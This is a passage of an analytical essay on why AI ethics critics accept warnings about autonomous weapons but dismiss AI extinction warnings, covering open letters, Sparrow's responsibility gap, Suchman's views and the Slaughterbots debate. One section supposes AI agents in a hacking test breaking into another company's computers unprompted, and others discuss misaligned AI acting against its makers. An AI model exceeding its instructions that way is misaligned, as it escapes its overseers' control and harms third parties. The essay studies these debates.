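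The second text, the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction, appeared on 30 May. It puts the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed. The center says in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The statement suits that purpose because it names no cause, culprit or remedy, so people who disagree about all three can sign it.

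The pause letter is more informative, because two of the three explanations predict that critics would have some sympathy for it. It blames people, namely laboratories in an "out-of-control race". It also cites precedents in a footnote, which lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as dangerous technologies that society has paused. But it doesn't explain how nonhuman minds would come to replace us. This slightly favours the explanation that critics want a concrete mechanism, although the critics who answered the letter complained mainly about other things.

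### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The pause letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. DAIR (2023) published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had made them first. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

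They wrote that the hypothetical risks in the letter come from longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future and that they consider dangerous. They said the letter left out the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They also objected to talk of powerful digital minds because it leads people to treat a product as an agent. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected by AI systems, including migrants, content moderators and gig workers, to have a say. They also protested that the letter's list of precedents described eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic", despite its long record of real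 harm.

The remark about accountability fits well with the explanation about human deployers. Someone who holds builders responsible can object to a company that sells weapons, and may distrust a story that blames the machine. Yet the pause letter was addressed to builders and demanded that they stop. Those who made the remark would presumably answer that the letter gave builders the wrong reason to stop.

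Their complaint about neglected harms is harder to reconcile with support for the 2015 letter, though it doesn't conflict with support for the Maven letter. Remotely piloted drones were already killing people in July 2015, but the signatories expressly excluded them and warned about weapons that armies might soon have. Mitchell said of the pause letter, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Someone living under the drones could have said the same about the 2015 letter.

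### Comparing the names

The table shows a sample of people from the lists of signatories. A dash means only that the person is not among the published names, which are a small part of the total for most of the letters.

| Who | 2015 weapons letter | 2017 founders' letter | 2018 Maven letter | 2023 pause letter | 2023 extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey | – | – | Signed | – | – |
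| Yann LeCun | Signed | – | – | Fake signature | – |
| Mark Bishop | – | Probably signed | Signed | – | – |
| Kate Crawford | – | – | Signed | – | – |
| Lucy Suchman | – | – | Signed | – | – |
| Toby Walsh | Signed | Organised it | Signed | – | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | Signed | – | – | Signed |
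| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Hugh Gusterson | – | – | Signed | – | Signed |
| Emily Bender | – | – | – | – | – |
| Timnit Gebru | – | – | – | – | – |

Two people in the sample clearly signed a weapons letter and later rejected a 2023 warning. Sharkey signed the Maven letter and told the Science Media Centre five years later that there was no existential threat. LeCun's name appears near the top of the 2015 letter in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. In BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, he calls the apocalyptic warnings overblown and says AI researchers mostly respond to them by "face palming".

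LeCun was running AI research at Facebook when he signed the 2015 letter and worked for its parent company, Meta, in 2023, so he isn't an ethics critic. He may have accepted the warning about weapons and rejected the one about extinction for a simpler reason, to protect his field's reputation. The 2015 letter appealed to researchers with that concern, and predictions of doom threaten the field's reputation as much as autonomous weapons do. This wouldn't explain Sharkey's views, because he has spent years criticising the field.

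Bishop, Crawford and Suchman nearly fit the pattern. Bishop had rejected warnings about superintelligence in print before he signed the Maven letter, and the John Bishop on the founders' list, who directed a centre for data analytics, is probably the same man. Crawford and Suchman are prominent critics of how companies and armies use AI. Their signatures show that they accepted the warning about autonomous weapons by 2018, but not signing the extinction statement doesn't mean they rejected it.

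Many people who warned about autonomous weapons later signed the extinction statement. Of the 100 names that ICRAC displays from the Maven letter, seven are also on the statement, including Bengio, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson and Jordan Crandall, who teaches visual arts. At least nine of the 30 people whom Portside names from the 2015 letter also signed the statement, including Russell, Hinton and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The higher share probably reflects Portside's selection, which consists largely of leading AI researchers and celebrities. Names can also match by coincidence. For example, a David Wallace appears on both the Maven letter and the extinction statement, but one taught at Michigan's School of Information and the other is a philosopher of science in Pittsburgh.

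People who fear extinction from AI do not necessarily oppose military AI. The statement's signatories include Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of the defence company Helsing, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has argued that armed robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Any explanation of why critics dismiss extinction scenarios but accept warnings about autonomous weapons therefore has to allow for people who hold the opposite position.

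### One sponsor, two receptions

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2015 weapons letter and the pause letter. It also published the founders' letter, and its *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018) publicised the Maven letter, with comments from Suchman and a link to sign it. The institute did not organise the extinction statement, but its executive director and other co-founders, including Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, signed it.

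By 2023 some critics openly distrusted the institute. The Stochastic Parrots authors wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. Mitchell thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the largest donor on the institute's 2021 list, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

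The institute's weapons letter didn't meet the same hostility, although Musk's name was prominent on it too, which suggests that distrust of the institute isn't the whole explanation. But the institute had existed for only about a year in July 2015, and few people would have associated it with longtermism. The weapons letter also had credibility from outside the institute because Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, had signed it.

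None of the ethics critics who opposed the institute in 2023 is among the published names on the 2015 letter, which weakens the comparison. The signatures we have from Sharkey, Crawford and Suchman are on ICRAC's letter. LeCun supported the institute once and later opposed it, which suggests that the content of the letters mattered more to him than the sponsor.

In September 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be preemptive, much like the one the 2015 signatories wanted. Wozniak signed all three of the institute's appeals. Yet The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes a field as divided as before, so framing the demand as a ban did not win over the doubters.

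### Missing names and false ones

The table shows no signatures from Bender or Gebru, but this doesn't mean they declined to oppose autonomous weapons. Only company founders could sign the 2017 letter. ICRAC displays fewer than a tenth of the Maven signatures, and Portside's copy of the 2015 letter names only 30 of the 15,178 people who had signed by then. Mitchell worked at Google in 2018, so she would more naturally have signed the employees' own petition. Gebru does sign open letters, including one in 2023 about whose voices dominate the debate on AI, which Free Press publicised in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*.

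Whether people sign also depends on who asks them. Casilli was among the first to sign the Maven letter because Irani had invited him. Irani taught at the University of California, San Diego, as did eight others among the first hundred signatories. A critic outside such a network might have agreed fully with the letter but never been invited to sign it.

Some of the names on the letters are false. Asia Economy's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the early signatories of the pause letter supposedly included LeCun, who opposed it, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. Anyone who compared the lists that week would have wrongly counted LeCun among those who accept both warnings. The institute then introduced checks on new signatures. It now says that it uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and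 staff review, and that it confirms some signatures directly with the person.

Even a genuine signature doesn't show why someone signed. Ryan Gariepy, whose company Clearpath Robotics had already called for a ban, was the first to sign the founders' letter and said that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now", unlike other forms of AI that were still science fiction. Bengio signed the letter because such weapons offended his sense of ethics and could lead to a dangerous escalation. He also thought they would hold back beneficial uses of AI, and that governments should handle them as they had handled biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Six years later he signed both 2023 texts.

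## Does it matter that people would deploy the weapons?

Someone who warns about autonomous weapons is mostly warning about people. An army wants to win without losing soldiers, or a dictator wants to stay in power, and the weapon helps. In the extinction scenario that gets the most attention, nobody wants what happens, and the machine carries on despite its makers. Critics may be responding to this difference. In steps, the explanation goes like this:

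1. A state or an armed group chooses to use an autonomous weapon, whereas in the extinction scenario the machine acts against the wishes of the people who built it.
2. A forecast about the weapons therefore needs only familiar human motives, while a forecast about extinction needs a machine that resists correction.
3. Whoever chooses to use a weapon can answer for it afterwards, and governments can agree beforehand not to use it.
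4. Critics are readier to accept a warning when it relies on familiar motives and leaves someone to blame and regulate.

The human frailty argument, which traces AI disasters to human misuse and error, starts from much the same thought. Swoboda and colleagues cite people who expect AI to amplify poor human decisions, or to worsen existing problems slowly until they amount to a disaster. Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". None of this requires a superintelligence. A critic who thinks this way can consistently support a weapons treaty, because a treaty restrains people.

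But the extinction scenario involves people too. Swoboda and colleagues count careless design, including failure to give a system the right values, as a human frailty. Engineers would have specified a runaway superintelligence's goal badly, and a company would have switched it on. The two warnings differ in what the people involved intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes autonomous weapons as misuse, because people deliberately use AI to do harm. It uses "misalignment" for harm that a system causes by pursuing the wrong goal, even though its makers meant well.

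They add that many risks have several causes, and autonomous weapons seem to be an example. An officer who launches a weapon at enemy soldiers intends to kill them, but not the family in the next street. If the weapon targets the family, the harm looks more like misalignment, although it doesn't require superintelligence.

A danger can also be unmanageable even if people cause it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that we may be unable to overcome our limitations well enough to deal with the risks. Leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun assess those risks so differently that at least one side must be badly wrong.

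### When nobody decides to kill

Campaigners against autonomous weapons object that no person decides on each killing. Peter Asaro, a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made this objection in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro*. The interview appeared in February 2020, a month before the attack in Libya. He said countries were testing the weapons but not yet using them in war zones, so his warning was still a forecast.

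Some of the dangers on his list require a person to deploy the weapons. During the Arab Spring, he recalls, the military refused to attack the public in Tahrir Square, and the regime fell. A ruler with robots wouldn't need soldiers willing to carry out such an attack. A small group could also use an army of robots to cause mass casualties. Other dangers require no human decision. For example, the automated border defences of two countries might run into each other and start a war that no politician or general had approved.

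Asaro also worries about who would answer for a war crime. Operators can't predict everything the weapon will do, so we can't necessarily hold them responsible. The state that deployed it can plausibly deny that it meant to commit a crime, or claim that somebody hacked its robots.

If critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons because there is a culprit, it is odd that Asaro, a leading campaigner against the weapons, expects the culprit to escape blame. If that explanation is right, a warning should also be less convincing when no person makes the decision, yet Asaro thinks the lack of a human decision makes the weapons worse. We can partly reconcile his view with the explanation by separating punishment from prevention. A government that escapes blame for a massacre still had to buy the weapon, and a treaty could have forbidden the purchase. Critics could therefore still accept the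 warnings because deployers can be regulated, but not because they can be blamed.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the complaint about blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject his argument but call it the most important one against killer robots, and they note that Human Rights Watch credited it in 2012.

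In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten others, but they don't justify the attack. If a person had done the same, prosecutors would charge that person with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the decision was the machine's.

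He holds that fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. He argues that we owe our enemies at least this much, and that without it we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement is also practical, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible for them.

The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, the weapon learns from experience and makes choices the programmers can neither control nor predict. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

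Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer who sent it into action for what it chooses to do. We hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, because they accept that risk when they decide to fire. Sparrow thinks this reasoning fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

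The remaining option is to punish the machine, perhaps by locking it up or destroying it. Sparrow argues that this would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in such a way that we would have seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare a soldier.

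Sparrow concludes that the weapons would be much like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be held responsible for what they do. Using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow doubted that the requirement would last. Battles were getting faster, and enemies could disrupt the link between weapon and operator. Once one country let its weapons attack without human approval, the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to label the target as hostile.

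Critics who think that machines only do what people tell them can't easily use this argument. Sparrow describes a weapon with something like its own desires and beliefs, a possibility he takes from writers who expected machines to equal or surpass us. He doesn't commit to their predictions, and he doubts that a machine will ever be a moral person. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. A critic with Sharkey's low opinion of AI should say the same about any weapon people are likely to build, in which case the commander is responsible and there is no gap. A critic who accepts the gap has accepted a good part of the extinction scenario, which is that a machine could kill for reasons of its own, against the wishes of the people using it.

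### The reply that commanders remain responsible

Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow with his own comparison to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and armed them, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is undoubtedly responsible for the killings they carried out. He gave weapons to people who weren't competent to use them. Letting a learner driver drive off alone is negligent in the same way.

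Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. Two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, and assuming their parents could not have foreseen it, the parents weren't responsible. But an army that trains and sends out a nearly autonomous agent knows what is likely to happen.

Simpson and Müller do concede a different gap, between responsibility and blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, everyone involved may have done nothing wrong, because a stronger bridge would have used money better spent elsewhere. Faults in some products can be detected only from statistics. If regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug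 is faulty. The company that sells it is responsible for the harm but may not be blameworthy. Killer robots could create the same gap. The relatives in Sparrow's example would hardly be satisfied to learn who was responsible and then hear that nobody was to blame.

Schulzke also answers Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that we can determine who is responsible from the military chain of command. If these replies are right, autonomous weapons have a responsible deployer, as the explanation requires. But Simpson and Müller use this conclusion to defend the weapons. They think killer robots are permissible if they redistribute the risks of war fairly, and they want governments to regulate how companies design and make them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, another reply to Sparrow, also finds nothing wrong with the weapons in principle.

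These defenders of the weapons aren't ethics critics, but they show that finding someone to blame can remove a reason for alarm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that military robots may terrify people because there would be nobody to punish. This is a philosopher's guess about how other people react, but if it is right, having someone to blame makes people less alarmed, while the explanation assumes it makes them more alarmed.

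Sparrow later made an objection that critics with a low opinion of AI can use more easily, because it doesn't depend on whether a weapon can have reasons of its own. According to *Robots and Respect* (2016), he claimed that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. The reply is that weapons already in accepted use are no different.

### Suchman on machine autonomy

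Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent 20 years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, opposes autonomous weapons but doesn't accept that machines are autonomous in the way people are. She helped write the Maven letter and had also signed the 2015 letter, although Portside's short list doesn't include her. So she had accepted the forecast three years before the Maven letter.

In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) explained why she had signed. She wrote that the signatories were worried about the "more mundane progression" of automation in weapons, not about a sentient robot. Armies were going to automate the step in which someone identifies a person as a legitimate target. Software can check whether a person fits a profile, but Suchman thought this removes the deliberation we normally associate with a decision. She also wanted to act early because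 governments find it harder to dismantle a system after they have invested money and political support in it.

She made a fuller argument to the CCW in April 2016 in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016). She defines autonomy as self-directed action, which for soldiers means following rules. But no rule can specify in advance what to do in every situation. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so a soldier has to work out on the spot who is a civilian. According to Suchman, a machine's designers must state unambiguously when it should act, and enemies will work hard to defeat the designers' assumptions.

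Testing doesn't solve this, because simulations can show that software meets its specification but not that the specification fits the conditions of a real war. Suchman took this distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defence programme, in the 1980s. She concluded that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war and that governments should prohibit them.

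Much of this is an empirical claim about machines that predates today's language models. Software now often acts on vague instructions, so it is less obvious that machines need unambiguous rules. Telling a civilian from a fighter who wears no uniform is still much harder, and soldiers also find it difficult.

Suchman makes another claim that would still hold if machines improved. She argues that neither a person nor a machine is autonomous alone. What they can do depends on how people and technologies work together, and some arrangements give people enough time to make a judgement and take responsibility for it. She feared that autonomous weapons would leave too little time for meaningful human control. The title of a later article by Suchman and Thimm states her view of autonomy, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (2024).

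On this account, a critic can hold people responsible for the whole arrangement and still object that it leaves nobody to judge each killing. The objection doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. Suchman's position therefore fits the deployer explanation better than Sparrow's does, although what alarms her is that the deployers are giving up their own judgement.

Suchman's views on extinction are less clear. Her *The uncontroversial thingness of AI* (2023) argues that controversy about AI can strengthen the idea that AI is a thing with agency. Warnings that AI will turn on us presumably do this more than most, so she has a reason to distrust them, but that doesn't mean she thinks they are false. According to The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), she regards the weapons now in use as early prototypes and expects more and more robots to kill "on their own". That phrase comes from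 the magazine's summary and fits poorly with the title of her article.

Even if every machine depends on people, those people may not control what it does. A machine can need people for electricity, repairs and instructions and still do something that none of them chose.

### If an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents break into another company's computers although nobody told them to.

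This case would have a human deployer that we could hold responsible, because the company built the agents and ran the test. But the break-in would still be evidence against the premise that machines act only as people direct, at least if directing a machine means choosing what it does. It would be much weaker evidence for extinction scenarios, which require a system that people can't stop.

A critic could still deny that the agents had any agency of their own. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle dispute the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual. Someone who agrees with them might want investigators to look at the company that designed the test and at whoever left a way out of it. That is sensible advice about whom to blame, but it doesn't help us predict whether the next agents will stay within their instructions.

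### A pathogen made with the help of AI

If critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons because people would cause the harm, they should also accept warnings about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. The terrorists would be as clearly responsible as an army that used autonomous weapons, and Grey and Segerie class both dangers as misuse. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI might make such an attack easier. It could help to design pathogens that are deadlier or more transmissible than natural ones, and language models could spread expert knowledge to people who lack it, while making genes to order gets cheaper. Terrorists are unlikely to obey a treaty, but governments can regulate AI companies and the laboratories that synthesise genes.

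Some doubters do accept that people could misuse AI to cause great harm. Mendez Maldonado, for example, worried about chemical weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off if AI threatened to exterminate them. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he did see an existential risk, but mainly from malicious use. This is what we would expect if critics accept warnings about weapons because people would deploy them, although neither man is an ethics critic. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI with biological weapons could kill large numbers of people, but in their example a superintelligence controls the weapons, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a human attacker.

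Sharkey's flat denial of any existential threat seems to count against this, since misuse is one of the pathways to extinction. But the statement he was answering named no pathway, and he may not have had biology in mind. He could also believe that an engineered pathogen would kill millions but that humanity would recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential only when humanity could never recover.

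To accept the warning about autonomous weapons, critics need only believe that the weapons will kill many people, so we should compare their reaction with how they judge a warning about a biological attack that would kill about as many. We don't know whether most ethics critics would accept that warning. If many would not, the involvement of a human deployer is not enough to make critics accept a warning. It doesn't persuade everyone, since Galliott and the sceptic in The Conversation acknowledged the people behind the autonomous weapons and still dismissed the warning.

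A critic who rejected the biological warning might still agree that terrorists would like to start a pandemic, but doubt that AI could give real help to people who couldn't otherwise make the pathogen. An autonomous weapon requires much less capable software, and critics can already see most of its parts on sale in drone shops.

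## Slaughterbots and the claim that the mechanism is concrete

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes, according to Crowder (2017). It opens with the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, showing an audience a palm-sized drone that dodges, recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. He has it attack a mannequin, then says a $25 million order could kill half a city. People the film never identifies later get hold of the drones. As Lawfare describes the plot, the drones can fly into the Senate and kill the senators on one side of the aisle. In another scene, according to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, they enter British lecture halls and hunt people who have shared certain political posts.

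The film was Stuart Russell's idea. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder about a meeting with a senior US defence official. The official had consulted his experts and assured Russell that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the Terminator films. Russell had been warning about something else, and he decided a video would make his point clearer. He wrote a one-page outline. The production company, Space Digital, kept little of it and added the sales pitch. Stewart Sugg directed the film, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it.

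Russell presented the film in Geneva during the November 2017 CCW talks. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the event. Russell also appears at the end of the film, warning that the technology already exists and that time to act is running out. He was a little more careful with Crowder, saying that all the components were available and no research breakthrough was needed, but that a product like the one in the film would still take serious engineering. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could manage it in under two years.

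In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that in Geneva the Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Human Rights Watch had once given a similar estimate, but as a reason to act. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI made the opposite mistake and thought the sales pitch in Slaughterbots was real.

Russell later signed the extinction statement, but he made the film partly to get Skynet out of the debate about weapons. He was pleased when newspapers began to illustrate the subject with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of Terminators. The film therefore encouraged its audience to judge the weapons separately from the idea of a machine that turns on humanity. *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

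### The argument from scale

The film dramatises an argument about how large a drone attack can be. A remotely piloted drone needs someone to fly it, so the size of an attack depends on how many pilots the attacker has. If the drones choose their own targets, that limit disappears. A few people can launch as many as they can afford, and mass production would make each one cheap. Once machines can kill by themselves, Russell told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software repeats the same task.

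Russell had been making this case for some time. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls a system scalable if having more of it is enough to increase its impact, and says autonomous weapons matter strategically mainly for this reason, rather than for any superiority over human soldiers. In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh warned of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously. Russell also thinks such weapons would be worse than nuclear bombs in some ways, because they could target one ethnic group, leave buildings standing, and let a conflict grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line.

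By this reasoning, autonomy hardly matters when an attack uses only a few drones. Russell said that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job, and that only an attack with tens of thousands requires autonomy. Most campaigners would disagree, because if it is wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, it is wrong even when it happens only once.

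With autonomous weapons, a shortage of operators no longer limits an attack, but someone still has to manufacture the weapons, sell them to people who want a massacre, and get them past any defences. Russell and three co-authors therefore overstated the case in 2018 when they called the potential for mass destruction "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

### Scharre against Russell

Paul Scharre made roughly this objection in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum a month after the film appeared. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reproduces the opening of his article, where he says that the film works well as propaganda and that its slick production hides "leaps of logic". He didn't dispute that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*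 (2018) quotes him listing four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody has an effective defence, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He found them questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful".

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Aguirre and Tegmark had helped found the institute that funded the film. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes the reply at length.

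They answered that mass production had already begun. American manufacturers were producing the Switchblade, a small flying weapon that an operator steers into a person, and selling a launcher that held several. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 small unarmed drones from three fighter jets and let them coordinate their own flight. The four expected that an arms race would make lethal drones smaller and much cheaper, and that production would rise steeply once one operator could launch thousands.

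These examples don't quite answer Scharre's objection. The Switchblade needed a radio link to a person, and armies bought it to kill soldiers. It could be turned on civilians, as Russell and his co-authors pointed out, but so could most weapons. Later events have shown that they were right about price and quantity. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* puts the price of an explosive drone at $500 and attributes 80 per cent of the casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones. The film's face-hunting drones have taken longer to appear. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* claimed that nobody was publicly developing them, and inferred that they might be neither easy to make nor useful. That no longer looks right. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler,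 Badman and colleagues (2024) describe the Turkish Kargu-2, which they say can use facial recognition to identify and target particular people. They also mention at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest that they can follow or attack individuals, though specifications are partly advertising and manufacturers are vague about what the weapons do in combat. But governments have built these drones to fight wars, not to wipe out cities.

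Scharre was most scornful about the claim that nobody could stop the drones. The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, he wrote, and chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Asked about the sales pitch, Russell told Crowder that an arms dealer would of course call his product unstoppable, but Russell also said he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. The Pentagon had been looking for one for more than ten years. Defensive swarms might work, but they would have to be in place almost everywhere in advance.

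The 2018 reply also made a comparison with the Blitz. Britain had every reason to find a defence against German bombers, but after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, less than at the start. This is a good argument against assuming that a strong enough motive will quickly produce a defence, but it doesn't show that no defence will ever come.

In Ukraine both sides have found defences that often work. Choussat (2026) reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, but that drones have been decisive anyway. These losses support Scharre's claim that countermeasures exist, but an attacker may accept paying four times as much for each hit if the drones are cheap enough. Choussat adds that defences have made drones more autonomous. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives manufacturers a reason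 to do without the pilot. The countermeasures Scharre proposed have therefore helped to bring about the autonomy that worried Russell.

The two sides disagreed most about terrorists. Scharre conceded that nobody could stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he thought these would fall far short of a military-quality swarm. Russell and his co-authors thought mass production would close the gap. Autonomous micro-drones would probably cost less than an AK-47 and, unlike human fighters, wouldn't need training, food or transport. They put the Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, probably enough to buy millions of drones if a black market offered them. They concluded that an arms race would shift power from governments, which treaties and trade restrain, to largely unrestrained groups.

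So far the evidence favors Scharre. War on the Rocks says that armed groups have used swarms only sparingly, although it predicts that terrorists will want autonomous weapons. No group is known to have carried out an attack on the scale of those in the film. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* doubts that any group would try, because terrorists who want to kill a crowd have simpler means, but does expect them to use drones for assassinations. The assassinations in the film are therefore more plausible than the rest of its plot, but they don't require a weapon of mass destruction, because one drone that gets through is enough to kill a particular politician.

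Scharre and Russell also disagreed about a treaty, though less than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre argued that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from building weapons at home, and might not even cover the drones in the film, which are fairly discriminating. Russell was concerned with mass production. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet no country mass-produces them, because the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large amounts off the market and requires chemical companies to check who is ordering. He accepted that small groups would find it easier over time to make a few autonomous weapons. Both men could be right, since a treaty might prevent mass production without stopping people from building drones at home. Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, rejects even this limited case for a treaty. He thinks treaties bind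 only the honourable and recommends building better weapons.

There is still no treaty, so events haven't settled this point. Russell gave a ban less than an even chance within ten years, nearly nine of which have passed. Scharre seems to have become more sympathetic. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he sets out a case for a ban modelled on the one against landmines. The argument is that armies could in theory use autonomous weapons responsibly, but they didn't use mines responsibly, so it is better to deny them the weapons altogether. He calls this a "pretty reasonable and defensible argument" but doesn't adopt it.

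Scharre's four assumptions are all about what governments and terrorists would do and how well anyone could stop them, not about how the drone works. The film shows concretely how one drone could kill one person, but it moves from the sales pitch to the massacres without showing who bought the drones or how. If critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons because the mechanism is concrete, that reason applies only to the single killing. The film's account of how drones could kill half a city is about as sketchy as the part of the extinction scenario that critics complain about.

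### Fewer assumptions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists, give a different reason for taking autonomous weapons more seriously than superintelligence. They write that the danger from the weapons "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" and so is closer. They complain that the weapons have nonetheless received little attention lately compared with superintelligent AI.

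They assume, and admit that this is optimistic, that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does, so their argument doesn't depend on swarms that wipe out cities. They argue that when armies replace soldiers with machines, fewer of the attacking country's own people die, and its leaders face less opposition at home. Those leaders then start or escalate wars they would otherwise have avoided. This doesn't require an AI that is cleverer than a person. But better weapons make the problem worse, so the argument differs from Sharkey's complaint that the machines are too stupid.

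A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. If a warning comes true only when every step in a chain happens, its probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that every step has a probability of 0.8. A chain of four steps then has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. We can divide the takeover scenario into eight steps, starting with a badly specified goal and ending with the death of everyone. At 0.8 each, its probability is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Somebody who finds each single step equally believable should still think the longer story less than half as likely.

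However, the number of steps depends on how we divide the story. If we split each of the four steps about war into two equally likely steps, each has a probability of about 0.89, and all eight together still give 41 per cent. Extra steps lower the probability only if they add something that could fail to happen. The superintelligence scenario does add such a step, because it assumes runaway self-improvement, which the weapons scenario does not.

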